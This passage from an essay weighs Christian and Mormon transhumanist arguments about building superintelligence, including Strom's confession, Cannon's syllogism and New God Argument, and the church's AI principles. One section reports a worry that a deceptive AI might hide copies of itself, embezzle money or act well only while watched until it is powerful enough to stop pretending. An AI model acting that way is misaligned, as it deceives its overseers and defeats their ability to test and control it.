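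To argue from love of neighbour to building superintelligence, Redding would need to show that it could relieve serious suffering that narrower tools could not, or could relieve only much later. He would also need to show that this benefit justifies the danger. The people it might harm are neighbours too, so the command to love them gives reasons both for and against building it.

In *AI and human flourishing*, the Christian Transhumanist Association says that AI can amplify discovery and care but can also concentrate power. As conditions for building it well, the association asks for human accountability and benefits that reach beyond an elite. An essay on the association's Substack, *Theological Anthropology in Christian Transhumanism*, names Christlikeness, not "transhuman superintelligence," as the ultimate goal of human life. A superintelligence might still be a means to that goal, but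 the essay does not argue that it is.

The leaders of the Christian Transhumanist Association do offer the premise that machines more intelligent than humans are coming. In *Super-Intelligence*, the association says that humanity stands "on the cusp" of them. It asks Christians to advocate for AI that is transparent and accountable, with published measurements of its effects. Redding adds a practical reason for getting involved early. He told Peters that many important decisions about the internet were made before most people understood them, and that people who dismissed the early talk as fantasy had no say.

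That is a sensible argument for engagement, but a Christian could act on it by testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour or campaigning for a moratorium. If superintelligence is inevitable, that gives Christians a reason to influence the people who build it, but not a duty to help. Its arrival would also be less certain if enough people refused to help.

The argument is stronger against permanently renouncing superintelligence. If a superintelligence was safe and could cure diseases that nothing else would cure, love of neighbour would count in favour of building it, and any Christian who refused would have to say what outweighs the lives of the sick. This rebuttal is internal to Christianity, because its premise comes from Jesus. But Jesus put love of God first, so someone who thinks that building a superior mind is an offence against God can appeal to the first command against the second.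 The Affirmation quotes both commands without explaining what Christians should do if the commands seem to conflict over whether to build a machine.

### Strom's Confession

The association's website also carries Caleb Strom's *A Christian Transhumanist Confession*, a statement in sixteen articles that is much bolder about AI. Strom judges technology by an action's consequences, the moral rules that apply to it, and its effect on the character of the person who does it, and he finds all three kinds of ethics in Scripture. He thinks transhumanists rely too heavily on consequences. A doctor who killed a healthy bystander and used the organs to save five patients would do wrong despite the better outcome, because people are not mere means to other people's ends.

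Strom gives two more reasons for caution about consequences. People in power can filter the evidence about them, and less suffering may not be a real gain unless people also become better. The first reason applies directly to AI, since the companies that build the most powerful systems control much of the information about their dangers. His rule about means and ends also makes it harder to justify accepting a small chance of catastrophe because one expects enough cures to compensate. Imposing a risk on people is different from killing them for their organs, but a builder who reasons this way is still using people who never agreed to the risk.

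The same document comes closer than any other association text to giving a religious reason for building superintelligence. Strom teaches that God created the universe to extend the love within the Trinity to other beings, "from microbes to post-biological superintelligences". He also says that humans should use technology to create "ever greater complexity and consciousness". Together, these claims suggest that God wants superintelligences to exist and that making them is part of what humans are called to do.

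Several of Strom's own claims weaken that argument. He admits that nobody knows whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be conscious, so building it might add no consciousness. He allows that more godlike beings may emerge elsewhere in the universe, in which case God would not need humans to produce them. He also condemns altering people's genes to fit them for particular economic roles. If AGI bears God's image "in a secondary way", as he believes, then designing one to do humanity's work seems open to a similar objection.

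His safety proposal is also hard to apply. Strom expects AGI to exceed human intelligence eventually, and he wants its makers to ground it in biblical figures such as the Good Shepherd and the Suffering Servant. He prefers this to imposing rules because he thinks the Bible's lesson is that a renewed heart matters more than following laws. But he doesn't explain how engineers could tell whether a machine had acquired the Good Shepherd's character or had only learned to talk like him.

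### The evangelical reply

Russell Moore made his comparison with a carnivorous vegan society in 2018, when about 130 people attended the association's first conference in Nashville. Religion News Service's *Should we live to be 500?* (2018) reports his argument that the Bible begins with God making humans in the divine image and then tells how God became human in Jesus, so transcending humanity is "contradictory to the biblical story at every point". Moore did not oppose technology. He also did not want to be an alarmist, and recalled that some Christians in the 1980s had linked supermarket scanners to the mark of the beast.

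His objection depends on what "transcending humanity" means. The incarnation is a serious reason against ceasing to be human, but it does not conflict with surpassing present limits on health and lifespan, because a person who lives to 150 is still human. Redding chooses the second meaning. Ashcraft quotes him as saying that he does not want humans to become God and does not think these technologies would make anyone immortal. This answer is harder to defend because *On the Magnificence of Humanity* (2026), a reflection by some of his colleagues in the association, refers to "truly becoming more than human".

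In *Compatibility Of Christianity And Transhumanism*, the Christian Transhumanist Association also answers the charge of contradiction by saying that transhumanism can mean the ethical use of science and technology to transform the human condition, with Christianity providing the ethics. This definition removes the contradiction, but it is so broad that it covers vaccination and clean water, and Moore could accept it without changing his beliefs about superintelligence.

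Smith (2022) put the objection more systematically in *The Impossibility of Christian Transhumanism*, arguing that transhumanism is materialistic and utopian and expects people to achieve immortality, whereas Christians believe in God, take the fallen world seriously and receive eternal life as a mercy. Lincoln Cannon replied in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Wesley Smith Still Lies About Transhumanism* (2022) that Smith does not get to decide what Christianity is for everyone, and that many Christians find Christianity and transhumanism compatible. This shows that people hold both views, but not that the views are consistent. The Affirmation is a better answer because it begins with God's mission and does not promise immortality. Smith's objection applies more strongly to Strom, who thinks God may overcome death "partly through technology", which raises the question of whether resurrection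 is a gift or an achievement.

Moore's commission, the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, had published a broader evangelical position in April 2019. About 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed its twelve-article *Evangelical Statement of Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) quotes the most relevant articles. The signatories denied that people should use technology to usurp the dominion God gave to humans alone, or assign technology human worth or moral agency. In the third article, they welcomed AI as an aid to moral decisions but insisted that humans remain accountable for what their tools do. In the last article, they denied that AI "will make us more or less human", which directly contradicted the fifth clause of the Affirmation as it then stood.

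They did not call for a ban on advanced AI, and they were confident that no future AI would usurp God as the Creator of life or replace humans as God's image-bearers. That confidence undercuts one religious argument for permanently renouncing AI, which is that it could usurp God's role. But it doesn't imply that AI will be safe, because God's plan could survive a disaster that killed a great many people. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the statement before publication, found it "anemic" about how sin affects the development of AI and wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do.

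Evangelical leaders have since become more worried. In 2025 Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore endorsed a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, a measure absent from the 2019 statement. Theological criticism of transhumanism has also become harsher. The Colson Center's *Transhumanism Is a Christian Heresy and a False Gospel*, which responds to the investor Peter Thiel, agrees that death is an enemy and that God made people to live forever, but objects to seeking eternal life through human ingenuity. The disagreement with Redding is therefore mainly about means, and he can point out that few evangelicals object to human ingenuity in medicine.

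### Peters's three tests

Peters is friendlier to the association than Moore or Smith are. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024), he calls its agenda "a healthy path forward" but proposes reversing its name. He argues that transhumanism takes priority in "Christian transhumanism" because it is the noun. He prefers "Transhumanist Christianity", so that the Christian mission determines which parts of transhumanism to accept. His study is a theological assessment and does not survey what the association's members believe.

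Peters requires Christians to thank God for human creativity, treat technology only as a means to religious ends, and be realistic about sin while relying on God's grace for salvation. The Affirmation's third clause meets the first requirement, but the Affirmation does not meet the last, because none of its clauses mentions sin or grace. Strom and the Substack essay fill this gap, and the essay says that "only grace transforms". A believer who knew the association only from its Affirmation would have some reason to share Peters's worry.

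Peters thinks the gap matters because greater intelligence does not cure sin. More powerful tools let people wage war more effectively, and much longer lives give them more time to sin. If he is right, a superintelligence could obey its owners perfectly and still make the world worse, which supports strict conditions on who may build and control one. His argument would support permanently renouncing superintelligence only if sin made every possible way of controlling it untrustworthy. Peters doesn't go that far, and in the Patheos interview he describes himself as "cautiously optimistic".

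His second requirement is harder to apply to superintelligence. Peters insists that technology is "only a tool", whose purpose humans must choose. In support he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about how people "would try to give the AI a goal". The word "try" matters because an AI, unlike a hammer, might pursue a different goal from the one its makers intended. Under Peters's rule, a superintelligence ought to be a tool, but the rule does not show that it would remain one.

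Redding distrusts attempts to guarantee AI's obedience by force. He told Peters that people who fear superintelligence want to perfect "tools of torture and psychological enslavement" to control it, and that either the machines will learn these methods and turn them on humans, or some humans will use them on others. This is an unfair description of much safety work, which includes testing a system before release and keeping the ability to shut it down. Redding instead proposes a half-joking version of the golden rule: "Do unto others as you would have a super-intelligent AI do unto you." Since future systems will learn from nearly everything people do, he wants people to set them a good example. This would protect people only if a superintelligence learned to value kindness as well as to recognise it. Redding has defended a more optimistic view of intelligence and goodness in *Playing God*,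 a talk on AGI.

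## The Mormon argument from becoming like God

Lincoln Cannon wants humans to become God, which Micah Redding says he does not want. Cannon's church teaches that humans can become God, and he argues from its scriptures that Mormons have a religious duty to use technology to surpass present human limits. Carl Youngblood, who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association and now leads it, has extended this reasoning to AI. If they are right, Latter-day Saints who believe the ordinary teachings of their faith have already accepted much of the case for building minds greater than human ones.

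### An embodied God and uncreated minds

Joseph Smith gave the boldest account of these teachings in April 1844, a few months before his death, at a church conference in Nauvoo, Illinois. He was preaching in memory of King Follett, a friend who had died in a well accident. He told the crowd that God "was once as we are now, and is an exalted man", and that they had to "learn how to be gods". He compared this to climbing a ladder and expected the climb to continue long after death. The church's magazine reprinted the first half of the address in 1971 as *The King Follett Sermon*. The text comes from four listeners' longhand notes, so some of the exact wording is uncertain.

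Lorenzo Snow, later the church's fifth president, had reached the same idea in 1840. According to a church manual, *The Grand Destiny of the Faithful* (2011), he put it into a couplet. The first line teaches that God was once what people are now, and the second reads "As God now is, man may be". Snow did not teach the idea publicly until he knew that Smith had done so. In *Becoming Like God*, an essay that Brigham Young University (BYU) reprints, the church now firmly affirms the second line but says of the first that "little is taught". Cannon's argument for a duty needs only the second line, but his account of how God came to be God depends on the first.

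In Mormon teaching, a perfect life is lived in a physical body. According to *Doctrine and Covenants 130*, part of the church's collection of modern revelations, God's body is "as tangible as man's". *Doctrine and Covenants 93* adds that people can receive a fullness of joy only when their spirit and the physical elements are inseparably joined.

Cannon and Youngblood both quote another line from section 93, "the glory of God is intelligence". The verse goes on to define intelligence as "light and truth", which, according to earlier verses, people receive by keeping God's commandments. A dishonest person who is very good at solving problems would therefore have little intelligence in this sense.

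Section 93 also teaches that intelligence "was not created or made, neither indeed can be". In Abraham 3, another Latter-day Saint scripture, spirits have no beginning but differ in intelligence, and God is "more intelligent than they all". Yet the same chapter refers to intelligences "that were organized before the world was", which suggests that God acted on them in some way.

The word "organized" reflects Joseph Smith's view of creation. He argued that the Hebrew verb in Genesis does not mean making something out of nothing, and that God organized the world from matter that had always existed, much as a person organizes materials to build a ship. The church thinks the mainstream Christian belief in creation from nothing widened the gulf between God and humans. If Smith was right, God's making and human making are the same sort of activity, though they differ enormously in scale and wisdom.

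### Cannon's syllogism

Cannon, in *Mormon Transhumanism*, builds an argument on these doctrines from four premises:

1. God commands people to use ordained means to take part in God's work.
2. Science and technology are among the means God has ordained.
3. God's work is to help people attain godhood.
4. A glorified, immortal body is an essential attribute of godhood.

Cannon concludes from the first two premises that God commands people to use science and technology to take part in God's work. He adds the third to conclude that they must use these means to help each other attain godhood, and the fourth to conclude the same about glorified, immortal bodies. He calls this both a religious mandate and a description of the transhumanist project. In an earlier blog post that The Good Men Project quotes, God only "wants" people to use these means. Cannon admits that the later claim of a command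 is controversial.

He also says that the reasoning is valid, but it has two gaps. One is that a command to use ordained means need not be a command to use all of them. A patient whose doctor tells him to eat vegetables has no duty to eat cabbage. Cannon could reply that the command falls on humanity as a whole, which should neglect nothing God has provided. Alma 60 in the Book of Mormon, which he cites, supports this reply, since it warns that God will not save people who fail to use the means they already have.

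The second gap is in the last step, where Cannon needs the further premise that technology is a suitable means of acquiring a glorified body. A tool can help achieve a goal without suiting every part of it, as a hammer helps build a house but shouldn't be used for the wiring. Technology might likewise help people toward godhood by spreading scripture or feeding the hungry, while glorified bodies come from God alone.

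Latter-day Saints will find the first and third premises familiar. The third rests largely on Moses 1:39, where God describes his work as bringing about human immortality and eternal life. The fourth is not quite right, because Cannon supports it with the verse about God's tangible body, and according to the same verse, the Holy Ghost, a member of the Godhead, has no body of flesh and bones. Cannon could repair the premise by claiming only that humans need glorified bodies to share fully in God's life.

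It is harder to say what technology would contribute. In *Becoming Like God*, the church teaches that the just and the unjust alike will receive immortality through resurrection, but only some will be exalted, through Christ's Atonement, obedience and the church's ordinances (sacred rites). An immortal body is therefore the part of godhood that everyone will receive anyway. Cannon answers that people may have to help bring the resurrection about. Jesus told his disciples to raise the dead, and Cannon imagines people in the future performing resurrection as an ordinance, an idea he traces to Brigham Young. A Latter-day Saint may believe this, but the church's essay does not require it.

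The second premise matters most for AI. Cannon cites the Book of Mormon, where God commands the prophet Nephi to build a ship and gives his family a compass. He also cites revelations in which God tells believers to study astronomy, geology and politics, and promises that they will learn the physical laws of the world. These passages show that God sometimes works through technology and wants people to learn, but they don't cover every invention, because Nephi, like Noah, had specific instructions and the compass wasn't made by people.

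Cannon has a partial reply in Doctrine and Covenants 58, which urges people to take up good causes without waiting for God to command each one. He therefore doesn't need a new revelation about AI. But the cause still has to be good, and Cannon writes that tools are neither good nor evil in themselves. Before he can count superintelligence among the ordained means, he has to show that building it would be good, which its religious opponents deny. His argument gives Latter-day Saints a strong reason to use technology in God's work, but no way to tell which technologies God has ordained.

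### AI as spiritual offspring

Youngblood's 2023 essay *Algorithmic Advent* connects the doctrines to AI. Many religious people doubt that a machine could ever think as humans do, because they believe minds depend on something nonphysical. Youngblood replies that Latter-day Saints cannot argue this way, since they regard spirit and matter as fundamentally the same. If a mind is a natural thing, people can in principle understand and reproduce it.

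Youngblood then addresses the verse saying that intelligence cannot be made, which seems to rule out engineers making it. He answers that God organised intelligences, and that human parents do something similar. They provide a body through which a child's intelligence can appear, but do not create that intelligence from nothing. He suggests that a computer with the right software and training might also allow intelligence to appear, and he compares the software to a spirit body.

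Whether this argument works depends on what the intelligences were before God organised them. The Millennial Star's *Intelligences* reports that some church leaders thought each had always existed as an individual, while others thought God formed individual spirits out of eternal intelligent matter. The church has taken no official position. If there is intelligent matter, people might learn to organise it themselves. If every intelligence is an eternal individual, engineers could at most build something for one to inhabit, and Youngblood gives no reason to expect that one would do so.

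He also suggests thinking of AI agents as "a form of spiritual offspring". The Latter-day Saint article *Our Identity and Our Destiny* (2013) gives believers a reason to resist this. It argues that people can become like God because they are his offspring and not mere creations, and asks whether an invention could ever become an inventor. By that reasoning, a machine could not grow into its maker's likeness unless writing software is a kind of begetting. Youngblood would probably reply that begetting is itself a form of organising, but this would blur the distinction between offspring and creations that gives Latter-day Saints their special hope of becoming like God.

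Youngblood worries that a deceptive AI might hide copies of itself, embezzle money or secretly build its own data centres. He compares such a system to his dog, who stays off the couch when people are around and climbs onto it when they leave. He takes his remedy from the Latter-day Saint story of a council in heaven, where God refused to deprive his spirit children of their agency and let them gradually prove themselves trustworthy. Youngblood wants people to educate AI systems in the same way.

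Giving an AI more power only as it earns trust is sensible, but as the example of the dog shows, a system that behaves well because people are watching could pass every test until it had enough power to stop pretending. In Abraham 3, God sees that the souls around him are good, but engineers cannot yet look at an AI and see whether it is good.

Youngblood also proposes that people "gradually merge with our machines". He argues that humans would stop progressing whether a superintelligence kept them as pets or hunted them as prey, and he counts both outcomes as forms of damnation. Merging might prevent this if people could direct the combined mind. But if the artificial part were vastly more capable, the human part might have no more influence than a pet.

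### Communal theosis and the claim of urgency

In *Our Spiritual and Technological Evolution*, Cannon (2023) also favours merging humans with AI. He calls AI "an extension of human intelligence", though he adds that this is true only for now. He predicts that without a deep synthesis of the two, conflict will almost certainly end in human enslavement or annihilation. He also insists that nobody should sacrifice human welfare to develop AI.

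In March 2026, Cannon gave this a more explicitly religious basis in *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion* (Cannon 2026). He argues that Mormons have misread Snow's couplet as a promise to individuals, and that its deeper meaning is that communities become like God together. He concludes that the main danger of AI is that its interests will diverge from human ones, and that the remedy is "intimate integration" under a shared purpose, a purpose he thinks religion is best able to supply. He warns that the opportunity to shape superhuman intelligence "is passing".

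The communal reading has good support. Doctrine and Covenants 130 promises that the "sociality" people enjoy now will continue in the life to come, and the church says disunity among exalted beings is impossible. Cannon's urgency, however, rests on predictions about technology, namely that superintelligence will arrive soon and that merging with it would align its interests with those of humans. No scripture he cites shows that either prediction is true, and a believer can accept everything he says about theosis while doubting both.

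Even if the predictions are correct, they give believers a reason to influence superintelligence but no duty to build it, just as the Christian Transhumanist Association's similar forecast did. A moratorium that worked would keep Cannon's opportunity open for longer. It would not deprive anyone of exaltation, because Joseph Smith taught that people will still be learning the principles of exaltation long after they die. People might die because of the delay, but that is Redding's argument from love of neighbour, which does not depend on becoming gods.

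Communal theosis may even be a reason not to build advanced AI quickly. If a community is supposed to become like God together, a few companies should not decide its future without asking the other members. Cannon warns that private enhancement without communal theosis is only "a more sophisticated form of selfishness". A Latter-day Saint could reasonably take this to support the public consent that the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands.

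### The church's own statements on AI

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2024) issued its first guiding principles on AI that March. Gerrit W. Gong, one of its twelve apostles, and a colleague presented them to employees, and Gong hoped for an approach that was "neither giddy nor alarmist". The principles govern the church's own use of AI and require it to support people's connection with God, be open about where it uses AI, protect sacred and personal information, and test what its systems produce. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Elder Gong shares guiding principles on artificial intelligence* (2024) welcomed them and described responsible AI as an effort to expand human intelligence and agency.

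Gong told the employees that people should bring body and spirit together "in new ways". In *The Church on Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2024) guessed that Gong was hinting at "spiritual procreation", meaning that people who develop AI repeat God's work of creating humans. Gong's later speeches make this reading unlikely.

In July 2025 Gong addressed religious leaders in Istanbul. The church's summary, *Apostle suggests three ways global faith leaders can act on AI-centered issues* (2025), gives his first point as AI "is not and cannot be God". In *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2025) quotes Gong warning of a modern Tower of Babel, objecting to power "concentrated in the hands of a relative few", and urging people to use AI "as a tool for good". Cannon praises the speech but thinks "tool" is the wrong word for anything that might acquire a moral compass. He points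 out that scripture calls people "instruments in the hands of God" without meaning that God exploits them. He proposes treating AI as a spirit child and future co-creator.

Gong was more explicit that November. Deseret News' *Church of Jesus Christ won't use AI to create images of Jesus* (2025) reports his view that the intelligence of God and of humans, understood theologically as light and truth, is not artificial and "cannot be". Youngblood could accept this and say that a machine would only express intelligence that had always existed. But Gong also said that AI cannot enter into covenantal relationships in any fundamental way. The church teaches that exaltation comes through covenants with God, so Gong's claim conflicts directly with Cannon's hope that AI will "become God with us".

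Church leaders have since taken similar positions. Deseret News' *Other faiths admire Latter-day Saint AI principles, policies* (2026) reports that they added four principles for members' use of AI to the church's handbook in December 2025. In March 2026 the apostle Quentin Cook told students at BYU to treat technology as "a servant, not a master", according to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026). In May, Gong warned an audience in Athens against a "winner takes all" race, as the church reported in *With a Moral Compass, AI Could Offer the Gift of Possibility* (2026). He said in a video the church released in June that AI can answer questions but "cannot answer prayers", as quoted in LDS365's *Video with Elder Gong* (2026).

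One apostle, David Bednar, has come closer to Cannon's second premise by describing AI and similar advances as "part of the Lord hastening His work". The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints quotes this alongside his warning that there are "no spiritual shortcuts". Cannon could fairly cite Bednar's description as evidence that God has ordained some uses of AI. But Bednar was advising members on how to use AI faithfully, not telling them to build a superintelligence.

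| Subject | What the church or its apostles teach | What Cannon or Youngblood adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exaltation | It comes through Christ's Atonement, ordinances and obedience | God commands people to use technology to help each other reach it |
| Intelligence | It is eternal, and nobody can manufacture it | People can organise matter so that a machine expresses it |
| The status of AI | A tool that cannot be God or make covenants | A spirit child that may become a co-creator |
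| What believers should do | Use AI without letting it replace revelation or effort | Merge with machines and shape superintelligence soon |

Members are free to explore the ideas in the last column, but they cannot claim the church's authority for them. The Good Men Project reported that the church had made no statement about the association when asked, and Cannon knew of no member the church had disciplined for transhumanist beliefs.

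### Why the argument stops at the edge of Mormonism

Cannon's argument rebuts, from within Latter-day Saint belief, the objection that making a greater mind usurps God's role. If God organises what already exists and wants his children to learn to do the same, the objector has to explain how making such a mind would usurp his role. Exalted children would not be God's rivals either, because the church teaches that they will always worship him. This defeats the claim that building such a mind is wrong in itself, but it does not establish a duty to build one. A Latter-day Saint can still object that a particular machine would destroy human agency or offer a false shortcut to exaltation.

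Other Christians can reject the third premise because they do not accept the Latter-day Saint scriptures that support it. Ted Peters, a Lutheran, interviewed Cannon for Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 5* (2023) and applauded his enthusiasm for technology. But he replied that every advance can bring death as well as life, and that only divine grace can free people from this ambiguity. Reformed critics object more strongly to any blurring of the distinction between God and creature.

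The Eastern Orthodox also teach theosis, but they hold that deified humans become gods by grace and not by nature, sharing in God's life without acquiring God's essence. In *Most Theologians Misunderstand Theosis*, Cannon answers that such humans are gods "by grace AND nature" and that they are the divine essence. He agrees that they remain creatures with their own identities, because he thinks this is true of every part of God's body. In his view, the permanent distinction between God and creatures comes from Platonism and doesn't belong in the doctrine of theosis.

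Some early Christian teaching supports Cannon. *Becoming Like God* quotes the second-century writer Clement of Alexandria, who taught that God became human so that people might learn "how man may become God", though the essay concedes that scholars can interpret such statements in different ways. The charge of Platonism is awkward for Cannon. In Plato's creation story, the *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman shapes matter that already exists, which is closer to Joseph Smith's account than to creation from nothing. Cannon's *Mormon Transhumanism* also counts among the forerunners of transhumanism early Christian authorities who drew on Neoplatonism, a later form of Plato's philosophy, because many of them taught people to become God.

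The distinction could be true even if it came from Greek philosophy. Orthodox Christians believe it because they think only God exists without depending on anything else, and Cannon's reply does not show how a creature could come to exist that way. He is asking them to change their idea of God before they consider his argument about technology.

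## The New God Argument

Cannon's best-known argument relies less on Mormon beliefs. He quotes no scripture and starts from a hope that many atheists share, that humanity will survive and grow into something far greater. He then tries to show that anyone with this hope should also trust in God. Bradford, West and Cannon presented the first version, *The New God Argument Begins* (2008), at a symposium in Salt Lake City. The argument is less neutral than it looks, since the Mormon Transhumanist Association promotes Cannon and West's *The New God Argument* as a case for "the distinctly Mormon conception of deity".

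### The premises of Version 4.0

Cannon has revised the argument many times, most recently in *New God Argument Version 4.0* (Cannon 2026), which he published in July. It concerns "superhuman" civilisations, which far exceed ours in intelligence. Whether they would also exceed it in compassion is something Cannon has to establish. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

1. Humanity probably will not die out before it becomes a superhuman civilisation (the Courage Assumption).
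2. At least one of these is true: humanity probably will die out first; our superhuman descendants probably will centralise power; or superhuman civilisations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
3. Our superhuman descendants probably will decentralise power.
4. Superhuman civilisations therefore probably would be more compassionate than we are.
5. At least one of these is true: humanity probably will die out first; our superhuman descendants probably will not create many worlds that reproduce their evolutionary history; or a superhuman civilisation probably created our world.
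6. Our superhuman descendants probably will create many such worlds (the Fecundity Assumption).
7. A superhuman civilisation therefore probably created our world.
8. So superhuman civilisations probably would be more compassionate than we are, and one of them probably created our world (the God Conclusion).

Steps 2 to 4 make up the Compassion Argument and steps 5 to 7 the Creation Argument. Both were already in the version from a 2022 book that the Polish philosopher Marek Wójtowicz examined in the journal *Roczniki Filozoficzne*. Cannon then called the Courage Assumption the Faith Assumption and stated it without "probably". The Compassion Argument depended on a forecast that "superhumanity" (his word for our superintelligent descendants) would have more "decentralized destructive capacity" than humanity has. Cannon now refers to power in general, and calls the alternative to decentralising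 it a singleton, a single authority with effective control over the whole world. He says the new wording does not change the intended meaning.

He also says that the argument "doesn't prove that God exists". It is meant to show that trust in humanity's superhuman potential commits a person to trust in something that may qualify as God. People without that trust can reject a premise without contradicting themselves. The argument is aimed at atheist transhumanists. In *Jesus Christ in the New God Argument*, Cannon (2019) says they can still deny supernatural gods and gods whose origins are alien to ours, but not natural gods who began much as humans did.

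An atheist can easily avoid the argument's conclusion by hoping for a superhuman future without thinking it probable, just as people campaign for candidates who are behind in the polls. Cannon writes that we may have practical or moral reasons to trust in such a future, "even to make it true", and this makes sense for something that effort can bring about. But the claim that a superhuman civilisation created our world needs evidence, because it is about the past and nobody can help to make it true.

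### What the logic can bear

Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, found the reasoning valid only if "probably" means a chance above 50%. In a survey he cites, people took the word to mean chances from 45% to 85%. At 45%, an event and its opposite could both be "probable", so accepting one would not rule out the other. Cannon (2025), in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, accepted this definition and called it unproblematic.

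But it makes steps 2 and 5 harder to defend. One of three options can be certain to be true even if none of them is probable. Suppose that one of the options in step 5 must be true, and that you put the chance of extinction at 30% and the chance that our descendants create few worlds at 30%. You then accept both the Courage and Fecundity Assumptions, but the chance that someone created our world may be only 40%. Cannon's conclusion is guaranteed to be more likely than not only if the doubts about his two assumptions add up to less than 50%.

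The God Conclusion has a similar weakness. If each half has a 60% chance of being true and the two are independent, there is a 36% chance that both are true. Someone could therefore accept every step and still think it unlikely that a compassionate civilisation created our world.

Wójtowicz made two other objections that are less convincing. He argued that superhumanity cannot both come from humanity and have created it. Cannon answered that superhumanity can exist before and after us "in different instantiations", just as a woman can be one person's daughter and another's mother. Wójtowicz also argued that Cannon assumes God's existence at the start, since he begins with superhumanity and ends by calling it God. But the opening assumption is only about humanity's future, and the claim that superhumanity created our world comes later. Cannon conceded that he should define "compassion" and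 "creation" more fully and explain more of the steps.

### Counting created worlds

The Creation Argument comes from Nick Bostrom. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), he argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman, by which Bostrom means technologically mature; almost no posthuman civilisations want to simulate people like their ancestors; or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

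The reasoning depends on counting people. Suppose one original world leads to 99 created worlds like it, all 100 worlds have the same number of inhabitants, and nobody can tell from the inside which kind of world they live in. Then 99 out of every 100 people live in created worlds, so an observer with no other evidence has a 99 in 100 chance of being in one.

Bostrom's formula also allows for civilisations that never create anything. If *p* is the share of original civilisations that create worlds, and *N* is the average number each of these creates, the share of people who live in created worlds is *pN* / (*pN* + 1). If *N* is 99 and every original civilisation creates worlds, that share is 99%. It falls to about 50% if only one civilisation in a hundred does so, and to about 9% if only one in a thousand does. Bostrom expected *N* to be so large that *p* would hardly matter unless it was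 close to zero. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its computing power.

The figure of 99 in 100 depends on several assumptions. Simulated people must be conscious, which Bostrom assumed and many philosophers and theologians dispute. The worlds must also have comparable populations. *A patch for the simulation argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrected the original mathematics, which had overlooked that most people could live in unsimulated worlds even if most civilisations ran simulations, if some civilisations lasted vastly longer than others before becoming posthuman. Finally, the observer must have no other evidence, a condition not met by a Christian who believes that God has revealed how the world began.

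Cannon also extended the argument from simulated worlds to created worlds of any kind. *New God Argument Version 3.0* (Cannon, 2014) replaces "compute" with "create" and labels the change a generalisation. *New God Argument Version 3.4* (Cannon, 2019) mentions terraforming and "cosmoforming", the engineering of a physical cosmos, as other possible methods. The extension makes the argument more acceptable to people who doubt that software could be conscious. But Bostrom expected enormous numbers of simulations because they would take few resources to run, and nobody has comparable grounds for expecting a civilisation to build even one physical world, let alone 99.

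The Fecundity Assumption is just as uncertain. Cannon thinks our descendants would recreate their history for the same reasons that people now study cosmology, archaeology and their family trees. Bostrom suggested that posthumans might learn nothing from such worlds, lose interest in them, or ban them because of the suffering in them. He recommended dividing one's belief roughly evenly among his three possibilities, which would leave about a one in three chance that we live in a simulation. Other philosophers' views vary widely. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, puts the chance at between 0.1% and 1%, and quotes David Chalmers's estimate of at least 25% or so. Wójtowicz thought the reasoning was closer to science fiction than to science. Some Mormons are also skeptical. Cannon reports in *Creation Argument* that Blake Ostler, who writes on Mormon theology,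 called him insane for believing the simulation hypothesis.

### From cooperation to kindness

The Compassion Argument starts from the danger that if millions of people could each build a weapon capable of killing everyone, a single person willing to use one would be enough to end their civilisation. Cannon concludes that a civilisation in which power is so widely spread will survive only if its members grow more compassionate. In Version 3.4, he argues that all intelligent beings need resources, so they keep meeting and must choose between conquest and cooperation. Those with roughly equal power are more likely to cooperate. As their power grows, they need to cooperate more, until their behaviour is "practically indistinguishable from compassion".

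Equals can also leave each other alone out of fear, as nuclear powers do, or because their defences are good. Early versions of the argument allowed for this by assuming that destructive capacity would grow faster than defensive capacity. Version 4.0 doesn't include this assumption, so a civilisation could keep its power decentralised and survive behind strong defences without becoming kinder.

A friend of Cannon's objected that people often feel compassion without acting on it, and suggested love as a better word. Cannon replied that he meant the behaviour that cooperation eventually produces, not a feeling or a motive for cooperating. The friend also thought superhumans need only be adequately compassionate, since humans had ended their world wars before killing everyone. Cannon partly agreed, but he expects survival to require more and more cooperation.

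His formal definition creates a further problem. Version 3.4 defines compassion as the "capacity to refrain from thwarting or to assist with achieving goals". A rich man who chooses not to feed his starving neighbours still has plenty of that capacity. If compassion is only a capacity, superhumans would have more of it because they were more powerful, and we could not infer from the conclusion how they would treat anyone.

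Wójtowicz asked whom this compassion would be for. The members of a civilisation may need to cooperate with one another to survive, but they do not need to be kind to beings who cannot hurt them. European governments cooperated in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to settle rules for claiming African territory without fighting each other, and no African took part. Cannon himself writes that when one intelligence is much more powerful than another, it is hard or impossible to predict whether it will cooperate or conquer. The creators of a world would be far more powerful than the people in it.

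Cannon tried to address this in earlier versions. In one, he argued that creators would treat us at least as well as they expected their own creators to treat them. In Version 3.0, he assumed that posthumans would share the experiences of the beings they created, and concluded that they would be compassionate "toward us". He now regards most of the older arguments as weaker special cases of the current one. But the current one does not replace the arguments about creators and their creatures, because it only compares superhumans' compassion with ours and does not specify toward whom they would be compassionate.

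Bostrom's 2003 paper contains a more promising connection. Simulators could not be sure that they were not in a simulation themselves. They would have to consider that their own simulators might reward or punish them for their conduct, and those simulators would have to consider the same possibility. Bostrom called this a "truly virtuous circle". It would give powerful beings a selfish reason to treat weak ones well, but only if they expect the beings above them to care about cruelty, and the state of our own world gives them little reason to.

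### Suffering and worship

Schwitzgebel argues that if our world has designers, they would be cruel or grossly irresponsible for allowing its suffering. He reasons that beings able to create a world could probably also intervene in it, and asks why they did not give Hitler a heart attack. He concludes that a world that came about by chance would be morally less troubling.

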